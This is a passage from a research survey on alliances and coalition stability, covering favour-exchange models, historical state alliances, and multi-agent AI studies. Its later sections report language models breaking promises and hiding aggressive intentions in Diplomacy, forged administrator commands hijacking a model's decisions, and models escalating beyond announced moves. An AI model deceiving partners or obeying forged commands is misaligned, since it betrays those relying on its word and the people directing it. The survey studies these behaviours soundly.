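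The threat of losing one partner is weaker when partners are easy to replace. In *Substitutability in Favor Exchange* (Çelebi, 2023), each additional relationship is worth less than the one before, and agents cooperate with some partners but not all. An agent with many partners may lose little if only the one it wronged leaves, so deterrence depends more on whether the others leave too.

Exclusive blocs also have trouble making the threat of expulsion credible. *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (1989) points out that expelling a member hurts the remaining members too if they would rather keep the group large, but it still finds in its model that ostracism can promote cooperation.

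### Will the partners hear about the breach?

A partner in another coalition can punish a breach only if it knows about it, and usually the victim has to report it. *Ostracism and Forgiveness* (Ali and Miller, 2016) shows that the victim may prefer to cheat someone else instead. Suppose A cheats B in the group of four. B knows that its relationships with C and D are worth only 4 once A is permanently excluded. If C asks for a favour before learning what A did, B does better to refuse than to report A and go on cooperating.

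Ali and Miller prove that, because of this temptation, permanent ostracism, the harshest punishment, supports no more cooperation in any relationship than the two partners could sustain by themselves. Temporary ostracism can support more, because if A will eventually return, B still has three relationships to look forward to and so more reason to tell the truth.

Ali and Miller (2022), in *Communication and Cooperation in Markets*, find that if both sides of a trade are tempted to cheat, traders report honestly only when the volume of trade is low. If only one side is tempted, the need for honest reports doesn't limit the volume. They recommend arranging trades so that only one side is tempted, for example by having one side move first. A customer renting time on a server could pay in advance, so that only the server's owner could gain by cheating.

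## Whether cross-cutting alliances restrained or spread war among states

States often have allies that are not allied with each other, and no higher authority enforces their promises. Their wars are therefore the longest record of how overlapping alliances fare under threat. In Jackson and Nei's model, an agent is safer when its allies have few ties to one another, but in Hiller's model, coercion sorts agents into separate blocs. Since the 1960s, political scientists have argued over the related question of whether ties that cut across rival camps hold states back from war or draw more of them into it.

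### Opponents on one issue, partners on another

Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, expected wars to become rarer and less intense as the world moves from two great powers (a bipolar system) to several (a multipolar system). In a bipolar world, every conflict sets the same two sides against each other, and each comes to regard the other as the enemy. With more powers, an opponent on one issue may be a partner on another. Suppose two states dispute a border but need each other's help to keep a third out of a nearby strait. Neither can let the border dispute end their cooperation at sea.

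They also argue that a state with several possible rivals has to divide its attention among them, so it reacts less strongly to each one and arms races escalate more slowly.

Dividing a state's attention among several rivals can make each confrontation milder without reducing total arms spending. Suppose a state matches 80 percent of any extra arms spending that it thinks is aimed at it. If one of two rivals spends an extra $100 million, the other adds $80 million, the first answers with $64 million, and so on, until the second has added about $222 million. If there are instead five states, and each treats a quarter of any other state's increase as aimed at it, the same first step leads each of the other four to add only about $83 million. But the five together still spend an extra $500 million, the same total as the two rivals.

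Wayman (1984), in *Bipolarity and War*, sets out Kenneth Waltz's reply. Waltz thought divided attention makes states more likely to misjudge one another. In a bipolar world, each great power knows which state to watch. Five powers have ten relationships between them, and if each can be friendly or hostile, there are 1,024 possible patterns, compared with two for a pair of powers.

Waltz's main example was the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after a nuclear attack, which deterred both. Each was also strong enough to control its allies, as the United States did when Britain and France seized the Suez Canal in 1956.

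### The number of powers and the pattern of alliances

Wayman argues that the two sides of this debate were partly discussing different things. Waltz's case depends on how many states can defend themselves without allies, while Deutsch and Singer's point about partners and opponents depends on which states are friendly with which. Two dominant powers can coexist with many states that have ties to both, and several great powers can split into two closed camps. Wayman finds all four combinations of power (two dominant states or several) and alignment (closed camps or overlapping ties) in twentieth-century Europe.

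| Period | Great powers | Alliances |
|---|---|---|
| After World War I, before Hitler's rise | Several | Loose, with cross-cutting ties |
| World War II | Several | Two closed camps |
| Early 1950s | Two | Two closed camps |
| Early 1970s | Two | Looser, with more cross-cutting ties |

Whether coalitions are exclusive or overlapping depends on who is allied with whom, not on how many great powers there are. Waltz's defence of a world with two great powers is therefore not a defence of two closed blocs.

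Wayman adds that looser alliances leave room for go-betweens. A state on fairly good terms with both sides can offer a neutral meeting place, as France did for the United States and North Vietnam in 1968. It can also propose terms that neither side would accept from the other.

However, a state can also exploit cross-cutting disputes. If it feels threatened on one issue, it may inflame another that divides its opponents. Some Arab governments disliked Soviet communism, but the Soviet Union won their favour by arming them against Israel. The new tie reduced hostility between them and the Soviet Union but made a war with Israel more dangerous.

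Testing any of this requires a measure of how far alliances divide the world into camps. Wallace (1973), in *Alliance Polarization, Cross-Cutting, and International War, 1815-1964*, noted that scholars had variously predicted that such division would bring more war, less war, or first one and then the other as it deepened. Wallace built measures of polarisation and cross-cutting that accounted for the shape of the alliance groups and for non-military ties, both of which earlier tests had mostly neglected.

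Wayman examined the major powers from 1816 to 1965, using data on wars between states from the Correlates of War project. In the twentieth century, war was more likely when alliances formed two tight clusters, but wars were smaller when two states held most of the power. In the nineteenth century, wars were also smaller when two states held most of the power, but tight clusters were not associated with more war. These are correlations, and states may have drawn closer to their allies because they already expected to fight. The two world wars also strongly affect the twentieth-century figures.

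### Abandonment and entrapment

Glenn Snyder's *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984) explains why a state may find it hard to hold back an ally. The state risks what Snyder calls abandonment, in which the ally fails to come when needed, and entrapment, in which the ally draws it into a war over interests it does not share. Guarding against one makes the other more likely. A firm promise keeps the ally loyal but encourages it to take risks, while a vague promise gives the state more influence over the ally but may lead it to look for a more reliable partner.

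Snyder finds this dilemma more severe among several great powers than in a world of two. When allies are about equally strong, each needs the other for its own safety, and each might find another partner. During the Cold War, Western Europe depended on the United States for its defence far more than the reverse, and it had no realistic alternative. Snyder sees this dependence as a major reason why NATO members kept quarrelling, since a quarrel was unlikely to end the alliance.

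*Thucydides' Trap or Alliance Trap?* considers how changes in alliances affect the risk of war between the United States and China. Its author sees US alliances weakening under Donald Trump and China hesitating to sign binding military alliances.

Britain's position before 1914 shows how difficult it can be to stay on good terms with both sides. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, realised that Britain's closer ties with France and Russia made Germany feel surrounded. But he feared that France and Russia would abandon Britain if he tried to reassure Germany. A firm commitment to France would have done more to deter Germany, but a vague one did more to restrain France and Russia. Grey's warning to Germany that Britain could not stay neutral came too late to affect German decisions. Historians disagree about whether taking a clear position earlier, for or against intervention, would have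 prevented the war.

A state acting as a go-between faces Grey's difficulty. It is well placed to carry proposals, but both sides have reason to doubt its threats.

### 1914 and the 1930s

Waltz thought a world of several great powers could fail in two opposite ways. States might follow a reckless ally into war because they need that ally for their own security, or stand back in the hope that others will stop an aggressor. Christensen and Jack Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, call these chain-ganging and buck-passing. They ask why the European powers followed their allies in 1914 but left the fighting to others in the 1930s, although Europe had several great powers both times.

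They answer that leaders had different beliefs about attack and defence. Before 1914, most expected a fast offensive to succeed. An ally might fall before help arrived, so each power had to commit itself in advance and fight at full strength from the start. Germany planned to begin with a rapid attack on France, even if the war started in eastern Europe. Russia had given France only lukewarm support during a crisis over Morocco in 1911, and France came to fear abandonment more than entrapment. Its leader Raymond Poincaré told the Russian ambassador that France would go to war if Russia did.

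By the 1930s, leaders remembered the trenches and expected defenders to hold out. Each power thought it could leave others to stop Hitler and join in later if necessary. This gave Hitler the chance to conquer isolated countries one at a time. Christensen and Snyder judge that leaders were almost exactly wrong in both periods, because defenders had the advantage in 1914 and conditions had become much more favourable to attackers by the late 1930s.

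In Jackson and Nei's model, agents know the defensive advantage γ, so they cannot misjudge it. European leaders acted on what they believed it to be. Two networks with the same alliances and the same real γ could therefore produce opposite behaviour.

Christensen and Snyder consider several other explanations. Distrust between France and the communist Soviet Union cannot be the full explanation, because republican France had formed a tight alliance with the Russian tsar before 1914. The lack of a border between Germany and the Soviet Union cannot be either, because Stalin still stood back after gaining one in September 1939. Their own explanation fits both cases well, but they developed it with both outcomes in mind, and two cases are too few to test it.

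The war of 1914 is also limited evidence about cross-cutting alliances, which connect states in opposing camps. It spread through links within each camp, from Serbia to Russia and then France on one side, and from Austria-Hungary to Germany on the other. It is evidence against chains of unconditional promises, which can form in a closed bloc as easily as in an overlapping network.

### Wars and alliances since the nineteenth century

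Jackson and Nei compared records of alliances with 95 wars between 1823 and 2003 in which at least one side had three or more countries. None of these wars was between two groups of at least three countries whose members were all allied with one another. On average, attackers had 61 percent of the possible alliances among themselves, and defenders had 33 percent.

This is good evidence that states rarely fight as two fully united blocs, but weaker evidence about whether such blocs are dangerous. A side with only one or two countries could not count as a clique, so a war of five close allies against one country would not be counted as a war between cliques. Wars between cliques may also be rare because cliques deter each other, or because rival cliques were uncommon for much of the period.

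Jackson and Nei also find a sharp change after World War II.

| Measure | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Average alliances per country | 2.5 (1816–1950) | 10.5 (1951–2003) |
| Chance that an alliance still exists five years later | 69.5% (1816–1950) | 94.9% (1950–2003) |
| Wars per country each year | 0.012 (1820–1959) | 0.004 (1960–2000) |
| Wars per pair of countries each year | 0.00056 (1820–1959) | 0.00005 (1960–2000) |

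If alliances ended at a constant rate, half of the earlier ones would have ended within about ten years, compared with about 66 years for the later ones. The fall in war is harder to measure. The rate of war per pair of states fell by more than 90 percent, but the number of states rose from 23 in 1816 to 192 in 2003, which increased the number of pairs from 253 to 18,336. Most of those pairs are too far apart to fight. The rate per country, which fell by two-thirds, is a more cautious measure.

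The later network contains large cliques, mostly within a single region, and a few larger states that connect them. Countries thus gained more of the dense ties typical of a bloc, while some also gained ties to several groups, so the network does not clearly support either side of the debate.

Jackson and Nei think trade explains much of the change, though they acknowledge the figures do not prove it. Exports rose from 7.1 percent of world output in 1950 to 17.1 percent in 1993. But they were 11.9 percent in 1913, the year before World War I began, and 11.7 percent in 1973, a much more peaceful year. A high volume of trade is therefore not enough to prevent a major war.

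Incomes also rose after 1950, democracy spread, and some states acquired nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons alone cannot account for the denser alliances in Jackson and Nei's model, but they could explain part of the fall in war.

The pattern of trade may matter as much as its volume. Jackson and Nei cite work by Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, which found that between 1950 and 2000 two countries were less likely to have a military dispute when they traded more with each other, but more likely when either traded more with the rest of the world. One plausible reason is that a country with many other partners loses less from a dispute with any one of them. If so, ties to many partners can weaken the restraint that each tie provides.

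### Peace between indirect allies

Ohio State University's *War less likely between nations that are “friends of friends”* (2017) describes a study by Skyler Cranmer, Weihua Li and two colleagues that tests indirect ties more closely. The researchers examined serious military conflicts from 1965 to 2000 and counted the steps between neighbouring states in the alliance network. Direct allies are one step apart, and states that share an ally are two.

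For states within three steps of each other, the chance of a new conflict was between 3 and 4 percent a year. To the researchers' surprise, it did not rise between one step and three, but at four steps it nearly doubled. If the risk is the same every year, 3.5 percent a year means about a 30 percent chance of at least one new conflict in ten years, and 7 percent a year means about 52 percent.

In one of their examples, Turkey and Iran avoided conflict from 1965 to 1979, when they were two steps apart. They lost this connection in 1980, and their disputes peaked in 1987, when one caused deaths. But Iran's 1979 revolution changed its foreign policy as well as its alliances, so the example cannot show which change mattered.

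The study also gives some evidence that blocs restrained war. The researchers divided the world into communities, groups of states with more alliances among themselves than with others. Nearly all members of a community were within three steps of each other, and states four or more steps apart were almost always in different communities. Much of the peace between indirect allies was therefore peace within a loose bloc. But the researchers found that indirect ties and communities each had a separate effect.

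Trade may also be a confounder here. *How do alliances trade arms?* cites Haim's finding that states in the same alliance community usually trade more with each other. Indirect allies may stay at peace because they are trading partners, because they share interests that led to both trade and alliances, or because a common ally restrains them.

A common ally may stay out of a dispute between its partners. The United States is allied with both South Korea and Japan, which dispute the ownership of a group of islands. According to *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?* (2024), the United States takes no position on who owns them and leaves the two countries to settle the matter. It wants both as partners against North Korea's nuclear threat. Because the alliances overlap, South Korea cannot count on American support in a conflict with Japan. This makes its alliance less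 useful, but it also makes a dispute over the islands less likely to spread.

### Alliances that follow from the threat of war

States form alliances partly because they expect conflict, which makes it hard to tell what effect the alliances have. Suppose B fears an attack by A and signs a treaty with C. If A then attacks, the treaty can look like a cause of the war, although A's hostility led to both. If A never intended to attack, the treaty can look like the reason for the peace, although A would have left B alone anyway.

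Campbell (2019), in *Alliances and Conflict, or Conflict and Alliances?*, tries to solve this problem by modelling two decisions together. A state that feels threatened decides whether to form a defensive alliance, and the challenger then decides whether to start a dispute. The statistical method allows for factors that influence both decisions but that researchers cannot measure well, such as the challenger's intentions and the ally's reliability.

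Campbell finds that, after allowing for these factors, alliances neither deter nor provoke attacks. The method requires a variable that affects whether states fight only by affecting whether they form alliances, and such variables are rare. The result also concerns defensive alliances in general, not overlapping ones specifically. Even so, it is a good reason not to credit alliances with the fall in war after 1950 or with all of the peace between indirect allies.

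The same doubt applies to trade. *The Evolutionary-Ecological Basis of Xenophilia*, which discusses peaceful relations between human groups, notes that trade often follows peace and can then strengthen it.

### Allies and enemies in the Second Congo War

In *Networks in Conflict*, König, Rohner and colleagues (2017) come closer to measuring cause and effect. They studied 80 armed groups that fought in the Democratic Republic of Congo between 1998 and 2010, including national armies, rebel movements and local militias. Among these groups they identified 96 pairs of allies and 118 pairs of enemies (reported as 192 and 236 because the paper counts each pair twice). Many groups had allies that were not allied with each other, so the war was not fought between two united camps.

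In their model, groups fight over a prize such as territory or minerals. A group's strength is its own fighting effort, plus a fraction of its allies' effort, minus a fraction of its enemies' effort.

To estimate those fractions, König and colleagues needed something that changed how much one group fought without directly affecting the others, so they used rainfall. Good rain makes recruits harder to find by raising farm wages, and it turns roads to mud, so a group fights less. If its enemies in a drier area then fight less too, the likely reason is the first group's reduced fighting. The estimates control for rain in each group's own area.

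When a group's enemies took part in 100 more clashes, the group took part in about 8 more. When its allies took part in 100 more, it took part in about 11 fewer. Fighting by neutral groups made no clear difference. So groups tended to leave the fighting to their allies, much as the European powers did in the 1930s. In Congo this reduced the violence, because there was no single aggressor that the allies needed to stop.

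Enmities had the opposite effect. In a simulation that made all enemies neutral towards each other, total fighting fell by 65 percent. Peace between the Congolese army and Rwanda alone would have reduced it by about 6 percent, although direct clashes between the two made up only 1 percent of it. A tenfold increase in the cost of fighting for the most active rebel group would have reduced the total by only 3 percent, because other groups would have fought more.

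A quarrel between two allies could also split a partner they shared. Rwanda and Uganda entered the war on the same side and supported the same rebel movement, the Rally for Congolese Democracy. When the two countries fell out, the movement split into a Rwandan-backed faction and a Ugandan-backed one, which became two of the most active groups in the war.

König and colleagues also found that groups with a common enemy were more likely to be allied, which fits Hiller's model, but that groups with a common ally were less likely to be, which is hard to reconcile with blocs in which every member is allied with every other. Groups based near each other were more likely to be either allies or enemies, and Hutu and Tutsi groups were more likely to be enemies. What a pair stood to gain in the contest barely predicted their relationship. VoxDev's *Fragmented civil wars*, a summary by the same researchers,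 nonetheless describes most of the alliances and enmities as tactical.

These results are the strongest evidence here that conflict spreads along hostile ties and that alliances can reduce it. They do not show whether two closed camps would have fought less, because König and colleagues did not simulate that arrangement. The simulations also depend on the model's assumption that each ally adds to a group's strength, and each enemy subtracts from it, in a fixed proportion.

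### How AI agents differ from states

Part of this evidence depends on geography. Cranmer, Li and their colleagues studied neighbours because few states can wage war far from home, and Christensen and Snyder's explanation assumes Europe's particular arrangement of powers. Software agents on a shared network may all be able to reach each other. If any of 20 agents could attack any other, there would be 190 possible pairs of opponents, rather than the 20 there would be if the agents formed a ring and each could fight only the two next to it. Access controls could work somewhat like borders, but operators would have to set them up.

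States also change their alliances slowly. Glenn Snyder assumes in his dilemma that a state has no time to find allies once a war begins, which he thinks has been true since about 1870. An agent that can replace a partner in seconds has less reason to fear abandonment or to follow a reckless ally, but its partners can join an attacker just as quickly.

Fast realignment can also change the effect of an intervention. When König and colleagues simulated removing the 29 foreign groups from the Congo war, fighting fell by 27 percent if the remaining groups kept their existing ties and by 41 percent if they could change them, because they ended some enmities and made new alliances. In other simulations, new ties made the intervention less effective.

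Finally, most states keep the same name, territory and neighbours for generations, so others can learn whom they have helped and betrayed. But an operator can copy an agent, erase its memory or replace the model that runs it, so old grudges and records of loyalty may both matter less. Rivalries between the companies or governments that own the agents could last much longer than the agents do.

Agents, like states, must divide their attention among rivals, and each additional rival gives an agent more to read. The agent may react less strongly to each rival, as Deutsch and Singer expected of states, or misjudge more of them, as Waltz feared.

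## Whether AI agents can form alliances and keep them

The arguments for a single bloc and for overlapping coalitions both depend on agents being able to make and keep agreements. AI agents with no record of a partner's past conduct have to either learn during training whom to trust or decide from a few messages.

Researchers have trained many agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward that measures how well it did, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards. At first it acts almost at random. When several agents learn at once, each has to adapt to others that are also changing, which makes trust hard to learn. An agent that relies on a partner early in training usually earns a lower reward, because the partner is still acting almost at random. It may therefore stop relying on others before any of them become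 reliable.

### The alliance dilemma

*Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) studies games in which one player can gain only if another loses. With three players, two can often gain by cooperating against the third. They face an alliance dilemma if each is also tempted to exploit the other (greed) or afraid of being exploited (fear).

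In the game Matching, three players share a prize of 1, and each chooses 0 or 1. If one player's choice differs from the other two, that player gets nothing and the others get ½ each. If all three choices are the same, each player gets ⅓. Suppose C always plays 0. A and B then face these payoffs:

| | B plays 1 | B plays 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays 1** | A gets ½, B gets ½ | A gets 0, B gets ½ |
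| **A plays 0** | A gets ½, B gets 0 | A gets ⅓, B gets ⅓ |

A and B do best as a pair if both play 1, which leaves C with nothing. But if B plays 1 with probability x, A gets x/2 on average by playing 1 and x/2 + (1 − x)/3 by playing 0, so playing 0 is better unless B is certain to play 1. Even if B plays 1 with probability 0.9, A gets 0.48 by playing 0 and only 0.45 by playing 1. Hughes and colleagues found that ordinary learning leads both agents to play 0 unless they already cooperate fully at the start. When both play 0, all three agents get ⅓, including C, which never adapts to the others.

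The dilemma in Matching comes from fear, whereas in another game, Odd One Out, it comes from greed. In Odd One Out, the player whose choice differs from the other two takes the whole prize. If C always plays 0, A and B could take turns playing 1 and average ½ each. But each would win more by being the odd one out every time, so learning tends to make both play 1, and C then wins the whole prize as the only player choosing 0.

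To see how common such dilemmas are, Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with three players and two actions. They tried 11 fixed strategies for the third player in each game and counted the game if any of them created a dilemma for the other two. They counted 54 percent of the games. Because one of the 11 strategies was enough, this figure may overstate how often dilemmas would arise in ordinary play.

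### Learning to sign contracts

Hughes and colleagues then tested a longer game called Gifting. Each of three players starts with five chips of its own colour. On its turn, a player must either give one of these chips to another player or discard it. After 15 turns, whoever holds the most chips of any colour wins a prize of 1, and players tied for first share it.

If everyone discards, all three players finish with no chips and get ⅓ of the prize each. Two players that give each other all their chips finish with five each and get ½. But a player that gives a chip and gets none back only helps a rival. Three agents trained in the ordinary way learned to discard everything. When the researchers replaced one agent with a program that copied a second agent's actions, the second agent learned to give, and the two shared the prize. Agents trained in the ordinary way could therefore learn to cooperate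 with a reliable partner, but they did not become reliable partners for each other.

To solve this, the researchers let agents sign contracts. At each step, an agent may name a partner, an action it promises to take, and an action it wants in return. If two agents' offers match, the contract is binding, and the game prevents either from doing anything else. Two agents that could sign contracts consistently shared the prize and left nothing for a third that could not. When all three could sign contracts, they competed for partners, and the number of discarded chips fell.

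In a second version, agents could break their contracts. An agent had six steps to keep its promise, and lost 1 point if it failed. This penalty was as large as the whole prize, so an agent could never gain by breaking a contract.

Agents penalized for breaking contracts are likely to learn never to sign any, because early in training they act at random and break most of the contracts they sign. To prevent this, the researchers made agents propose a randomly chosen contract at least half the time during training. The agents first agreed to give each other nothing and later learned to exchange chips. Two of them would then get ½ each and the third would get nothing. They gave fewer chips than under binding contracts, probably because some agents still broke their promises.

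These results show that learning agents can use enforcement when someone provides it, but not that they can build trust without it. Hughes and colleagues leave open how a system of contracts might emerge by itself. The results also provide little evidence about a grand coalition of all three players, because the prize in Gifting is fixed and each player would earn ⅓, the same as with no alliance.

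An agent could hold only one contract at a time, with one partner. Once it had kept or broken that contract, it could sign another with a different agent. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that real institutions hold many contracts at once, some with several partners.

The rules of Gifting suggest that a second contract might give an agent only a short-lived lead, like that of the hub in a set of free trade agreements. Suppose A swaps two chips with B and two with C, and everyone discards the rest. A finishes with four chips and the others with two each, so A takes the whole prize. But after their swaps with A, B and C each have three of their own chips left. If they swap those with each other instead of discarding them, they finish with five each and A gets nothing.

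### Teams that share one goal

Hughes and colleagues distinguish their problem from earlier learning research that assumes agents will cooperate, including work on coalition formation by their co-author Yoram Bachrach and others. Newer research on cooperative learning often makes the same assumption and focuses on how to organise the agents.

When a team of agents earns a single reward, a learning method has to work out how much each agent contributed. Most methods do this as if all the agents formed one grand coalition. *Nucleolus Credit Assignment for Effective Coalitions in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) lets the agents split into small teams instead. All the agents start in one coalition, break into a separate team for each part of the task, and reunite when those parts are done. In the combat game StarCraft, for example, agents that attack the same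 enemy unit form a team. Membership changes during the game, but an agent cannot be in two teams at once.

The method divides the reward using the nucleolus, a solution from cooperative game theory. A group's excess is what it could earn on its own minus what its members receive under a given division. The nucleolus is the division that makes the largest excess as small as possible, then the second largest, and so on.

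In Airiau's example, A and B can earn 90, A and C can earn 80, and B and C can earn 70. If all three together can earn only 110, the core is empty. The nucleolus gives A about 46.7, B about 36.7 and C about 26.7. Each pair would gain about 6.7 by leaving, and any other division would give at least one pair more to gain. The nucleolus therefore equalizes the pairs' incentives to leave, but it can't remove them because no stable division exists.

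Li and colleagues report that their agents learned faster and won more often than agents trained with four other methods, especially on the hardest StarCraft maps. This is evidence that several small teams can do better than one undivided team when the work has separate parts. It is much weaker evidence about whether agents keep their agreements, because these agents pursue the same overall task and none of them gains if the others fail.

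### Alliances in Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy is a harder test because allies can talk freely and betray each other. Seven players each control a European power before the First World War and compete for 34 supply centres, which support their armies and fleets. In each round they exchange private messages, in which no promise is binding, then write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once. A player wins outright by capturing 18 centres, more than half the total, so two allies cannot both win and must eventually settle for a draw or turn on each other.

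AI systems reached a high level in Diplomacy before general-purpose language models could play it well. Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022, combined a small language model with a separate planning system and played as well as strong human players. A later analysis by Wongkamjan and colleagues attributed its success mainly to better strategy, not better communication. Diplodocus, a related system, played a version without messages. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), players in that version make some moves mainly to signal their intentions, so an alliance can begin without an explicit promise.

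General-purpose models were much weaker at first. *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models such as GPT-4o and o1 on planning problems and games, including Diplomacy. Most did poorly at cooperation and negotiation. Interacting with many other players also made otherwise good planners, such as o1, reason less coherently.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, August 2025) presents software that lets almost any language model play the full game of Diplomacy, including negotiation, without special training. In the main test, the tested model always played France against six copies of a small model, Devstral Small. Players had three rounds of messages before each set of moves, and games ended no later than the game year 1925.

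They also tracked the promises that four models made over eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o identified the promises in France's messages and sorted them into four types, and another checked whether France's next orders kept them. The table gives the share of promises that each model broke.

| Model | Non-aggression | Non-interference | Joint attack | Support for another unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
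| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

All four models broke most of their promises to help someone and kept most of their promises to leave someone alone, although Kimi K2 broke nearly half its non-aggression pacts. The average rate of broken promises ranged from 35.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2 percent for Kimi K2. Part of this gap arose because Kimi K2 offered joint attacks almost twice as often as Gemini, but with Gemini's mix of promises it would still have broken about 48 percent. Most of the gap therefore comes from how readily Kimi K2 attacked or interfered with players it had promised to leave alone.

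These rates probably overstate deliberate betrayal. Duffy and colleagues also counted a promise as broken if the model failed to act, and the game rejected between 6 and 14 percent of the orders that models gave in the main test. Models seldom used support orders and often got them wrong. A model that promised support and then wrote an invalid order may have meant to keep its promise.

The rates at which players kept promises of peace may overstate their loyalty, because a player can keep such a promise by doing nothing. Before the researchers rewrote the instructions to encourage attacks, Mistral Small ordered its units to stay where they were 58.9 percent of the time.

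The judge, GPT-4o, was also imperfect. In a check on 50 messages, different runs agreed 84 percent of the time. The check compared the model only with itself, so it could not reveal mistakes that every run made.

An ally that fails to turn up does the same damage whether it lied or made a mistake. In Jackson and Nei's ring of five agents, if the defensive advantage γ is 3, agent 3 needs all three of its allies to attack agent 1 successfully. If each ally independently keeps a promise to attack 40 percent of the time, about the rate for three of these models, all three turn up about 6 percent of the time. Unreliable agents would therefore find large joint attacks difficult, but their victims could not rely on help either, because the models kept only a quarter to a third of their promises to support another unit.

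### Friendship, persuasion and forged orders

Duffy and colleagues also asked each model to rate its relationship with every other power, from enemy to ally. The ratings a power received usually fell as its army grew, but OpenAI's o3 stayed on good terms with the others while building a large army.

The researchers suspected that these friendships hurt o3's results by making it reluctant to take territory from allies. They had o3 and Kimi K2 play the same games without messages. A power's score is the number of years it survives plus the number of centres it holds, with a bonus for winning early. With messages, o3 scored only 0.65 points more than Kimi K2, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Without messages, it scored 3.1 points more, a much clearer difference. This fits the suspicion, but a clear gap in one test and an unclear one in the other do not prove that negotiation caused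 the change.

In another experiment, Turkey began as the enemy of all six other powers and had one round of messages to win any of them over. Mistral Small played the other six. The researchers told Turkey which method of persuasion to use and ran 20 trials of each. Lies worked 11 percent of the time, while forged administrator commands to obey Turkey worked 31 percent of the time.

If a rival can take over an AI agent's decisions with a forged command, the agent's allies can't rely on its promises, even when it intends to keep them. States don't face this threat in quite the same form, because a state may deceive another state's leaders but can rarely take over their decisions with a single message. An agent in several coalitions may also read messages from more partners, any of which could carry a forged command. The experiment tested only one small model as the target, and other models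 may resist such commands better.

### How models negotiate compared with people

In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) compared language models with human players. They used a language model to label messages from about 4,000 human games for eight tactics, such as discussing moves, building rapport, apologising and offering reassurance.

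Players who used any of these tactics tended to gain more supply centres that year. Discussing specific moves had the strongest correlation with gains, but at 0.24 it accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation. Winners used more of the tactics than losers, even when they held the same number of centres. This does not show that talking caused the success, because players with good prospects may have more offers to discuss and more people willing to answer.

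The researchers then took 1,000 moments from the human games and had three models each write a single reply at each one in place of the human player. The models were small, with 8 to 24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). All three used the tactics differently from people and were especially poor at sharing personal thoughts and offering reassurance. A model trained mainly on mathematical and coding problems was the furthest from human style.

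Further training on 18,420 human messages brought the models closer to human style. However, the researchers chose messages from periods in which the sender gained centres, whether or not the sender kept its promises, so some may have reassured a victim just before an attack. The models also never played a full game, so the study can't show whether more human-like messages would lead to longer alliances or only to more convincing lies.

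### Evidence from newer models

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested more capable models in six games where keeping a public promise could conflict with self-interest. On one of its six measures of lying, the average rate was 57 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 64 percent for GPT-5 and 68 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Group size made almost no difference to these averages, but rates differed greatly between games. For groups of one size, Claude's rate ranged from 33 percent in one game to 100 percent in another. On a different measure, its average was as low as 13 percent. A single rate is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust a model as an ally.

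An agent's record in minor matters may also be a poor guide to what it will do when more is at stake. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), pairs of models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model announced its intended move and then chose its actual one. Claude and GPT-5.2 followed through 72 to 75 percent of the time, and Gemini half the time. But Claude was reliable mainly at low levels of escalation. At high levels, it often went further than it had announced. GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for restraint when a deadline approached. The game had only two sides and no allies, but agents that choose partners by reputation could make the same mistake as these models' opponents and rely too much on past behavior.

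Training may teach models to use alliances to hide aggressive intentions. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies possible patterns in language models trained by reinforcement learning on the game Diplomacy, including alliance proposals built around a shared adversary and diplomatic messages that hide aggressive intentions. An AI model suggested some of these patterns, so they still need checking and don't show how often the behavior occurs. The appeal to a shared adversary fits the pattern of alliances in the Congo war.

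Current models can cooperate well when they cannot change sides. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, November 2026) describes many matches of Blood on the Clocktower, a party game in which a secret evil team tries to kill the good players before they find and execute its leader. The evil players know their teammates from the start. Models on the evil team carried out elaborate joint deceptions, while those on the good team pooled information to expose them. This is good evidence that models can coordinate a secret plan, but the models had little reason to betray their side because the game assigned the teams and each team won or lost together.

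### One alliance or several at once

Most of these experiments fix in advance how many coalitions an agent may join. The table compares the experiments with two studies discussed earlier, by Guo and colleagues and by Cohen.

| Study | Memberships allowed at once | Can agents change partners? | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues, Gifting | One contract with one partner | Yes, after each contract | Whether contracts produce alliances |
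| Li and colleagues, StarCraft | One team | Yes, as the task changes | Learning speed and wins |
| Guo and colleagues, question answering | One group | Yes | Whether agents want to move |
| Patel, Blood on the Clocktower | One assigned team | No | Deception and detection |
| Duffy and colleagues, Diplomacy | Any number of private agreements | Yes | Promises kept and game scores |
| Cohen, artificial games | One or several | Yes | Whether past records reveal stable teams |

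Four of the six therefore provide evidence about coordination or commitment but cannot show whether overlap helps or hurts. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) also models exclusive groups of language-model agents. It reports stability rates identical to those of Guo and colleagues, both with a special prompt for reasoning about coalitions and with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, so these rates should probably not count as independent support.

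*The Deterministic Horizon* adds a guarantee of stability that weakens as the number of agents grows. If each agent has a 2 percent chance of misjudging whether to move, a grouping of four agents is stable at least 92 percent of the time, and a grouping of 16 at least 68 percent. A further allowance for error lowers both figures. Like the test that Guo and colleagues used, the guarantee covers only agents that move one at a time.

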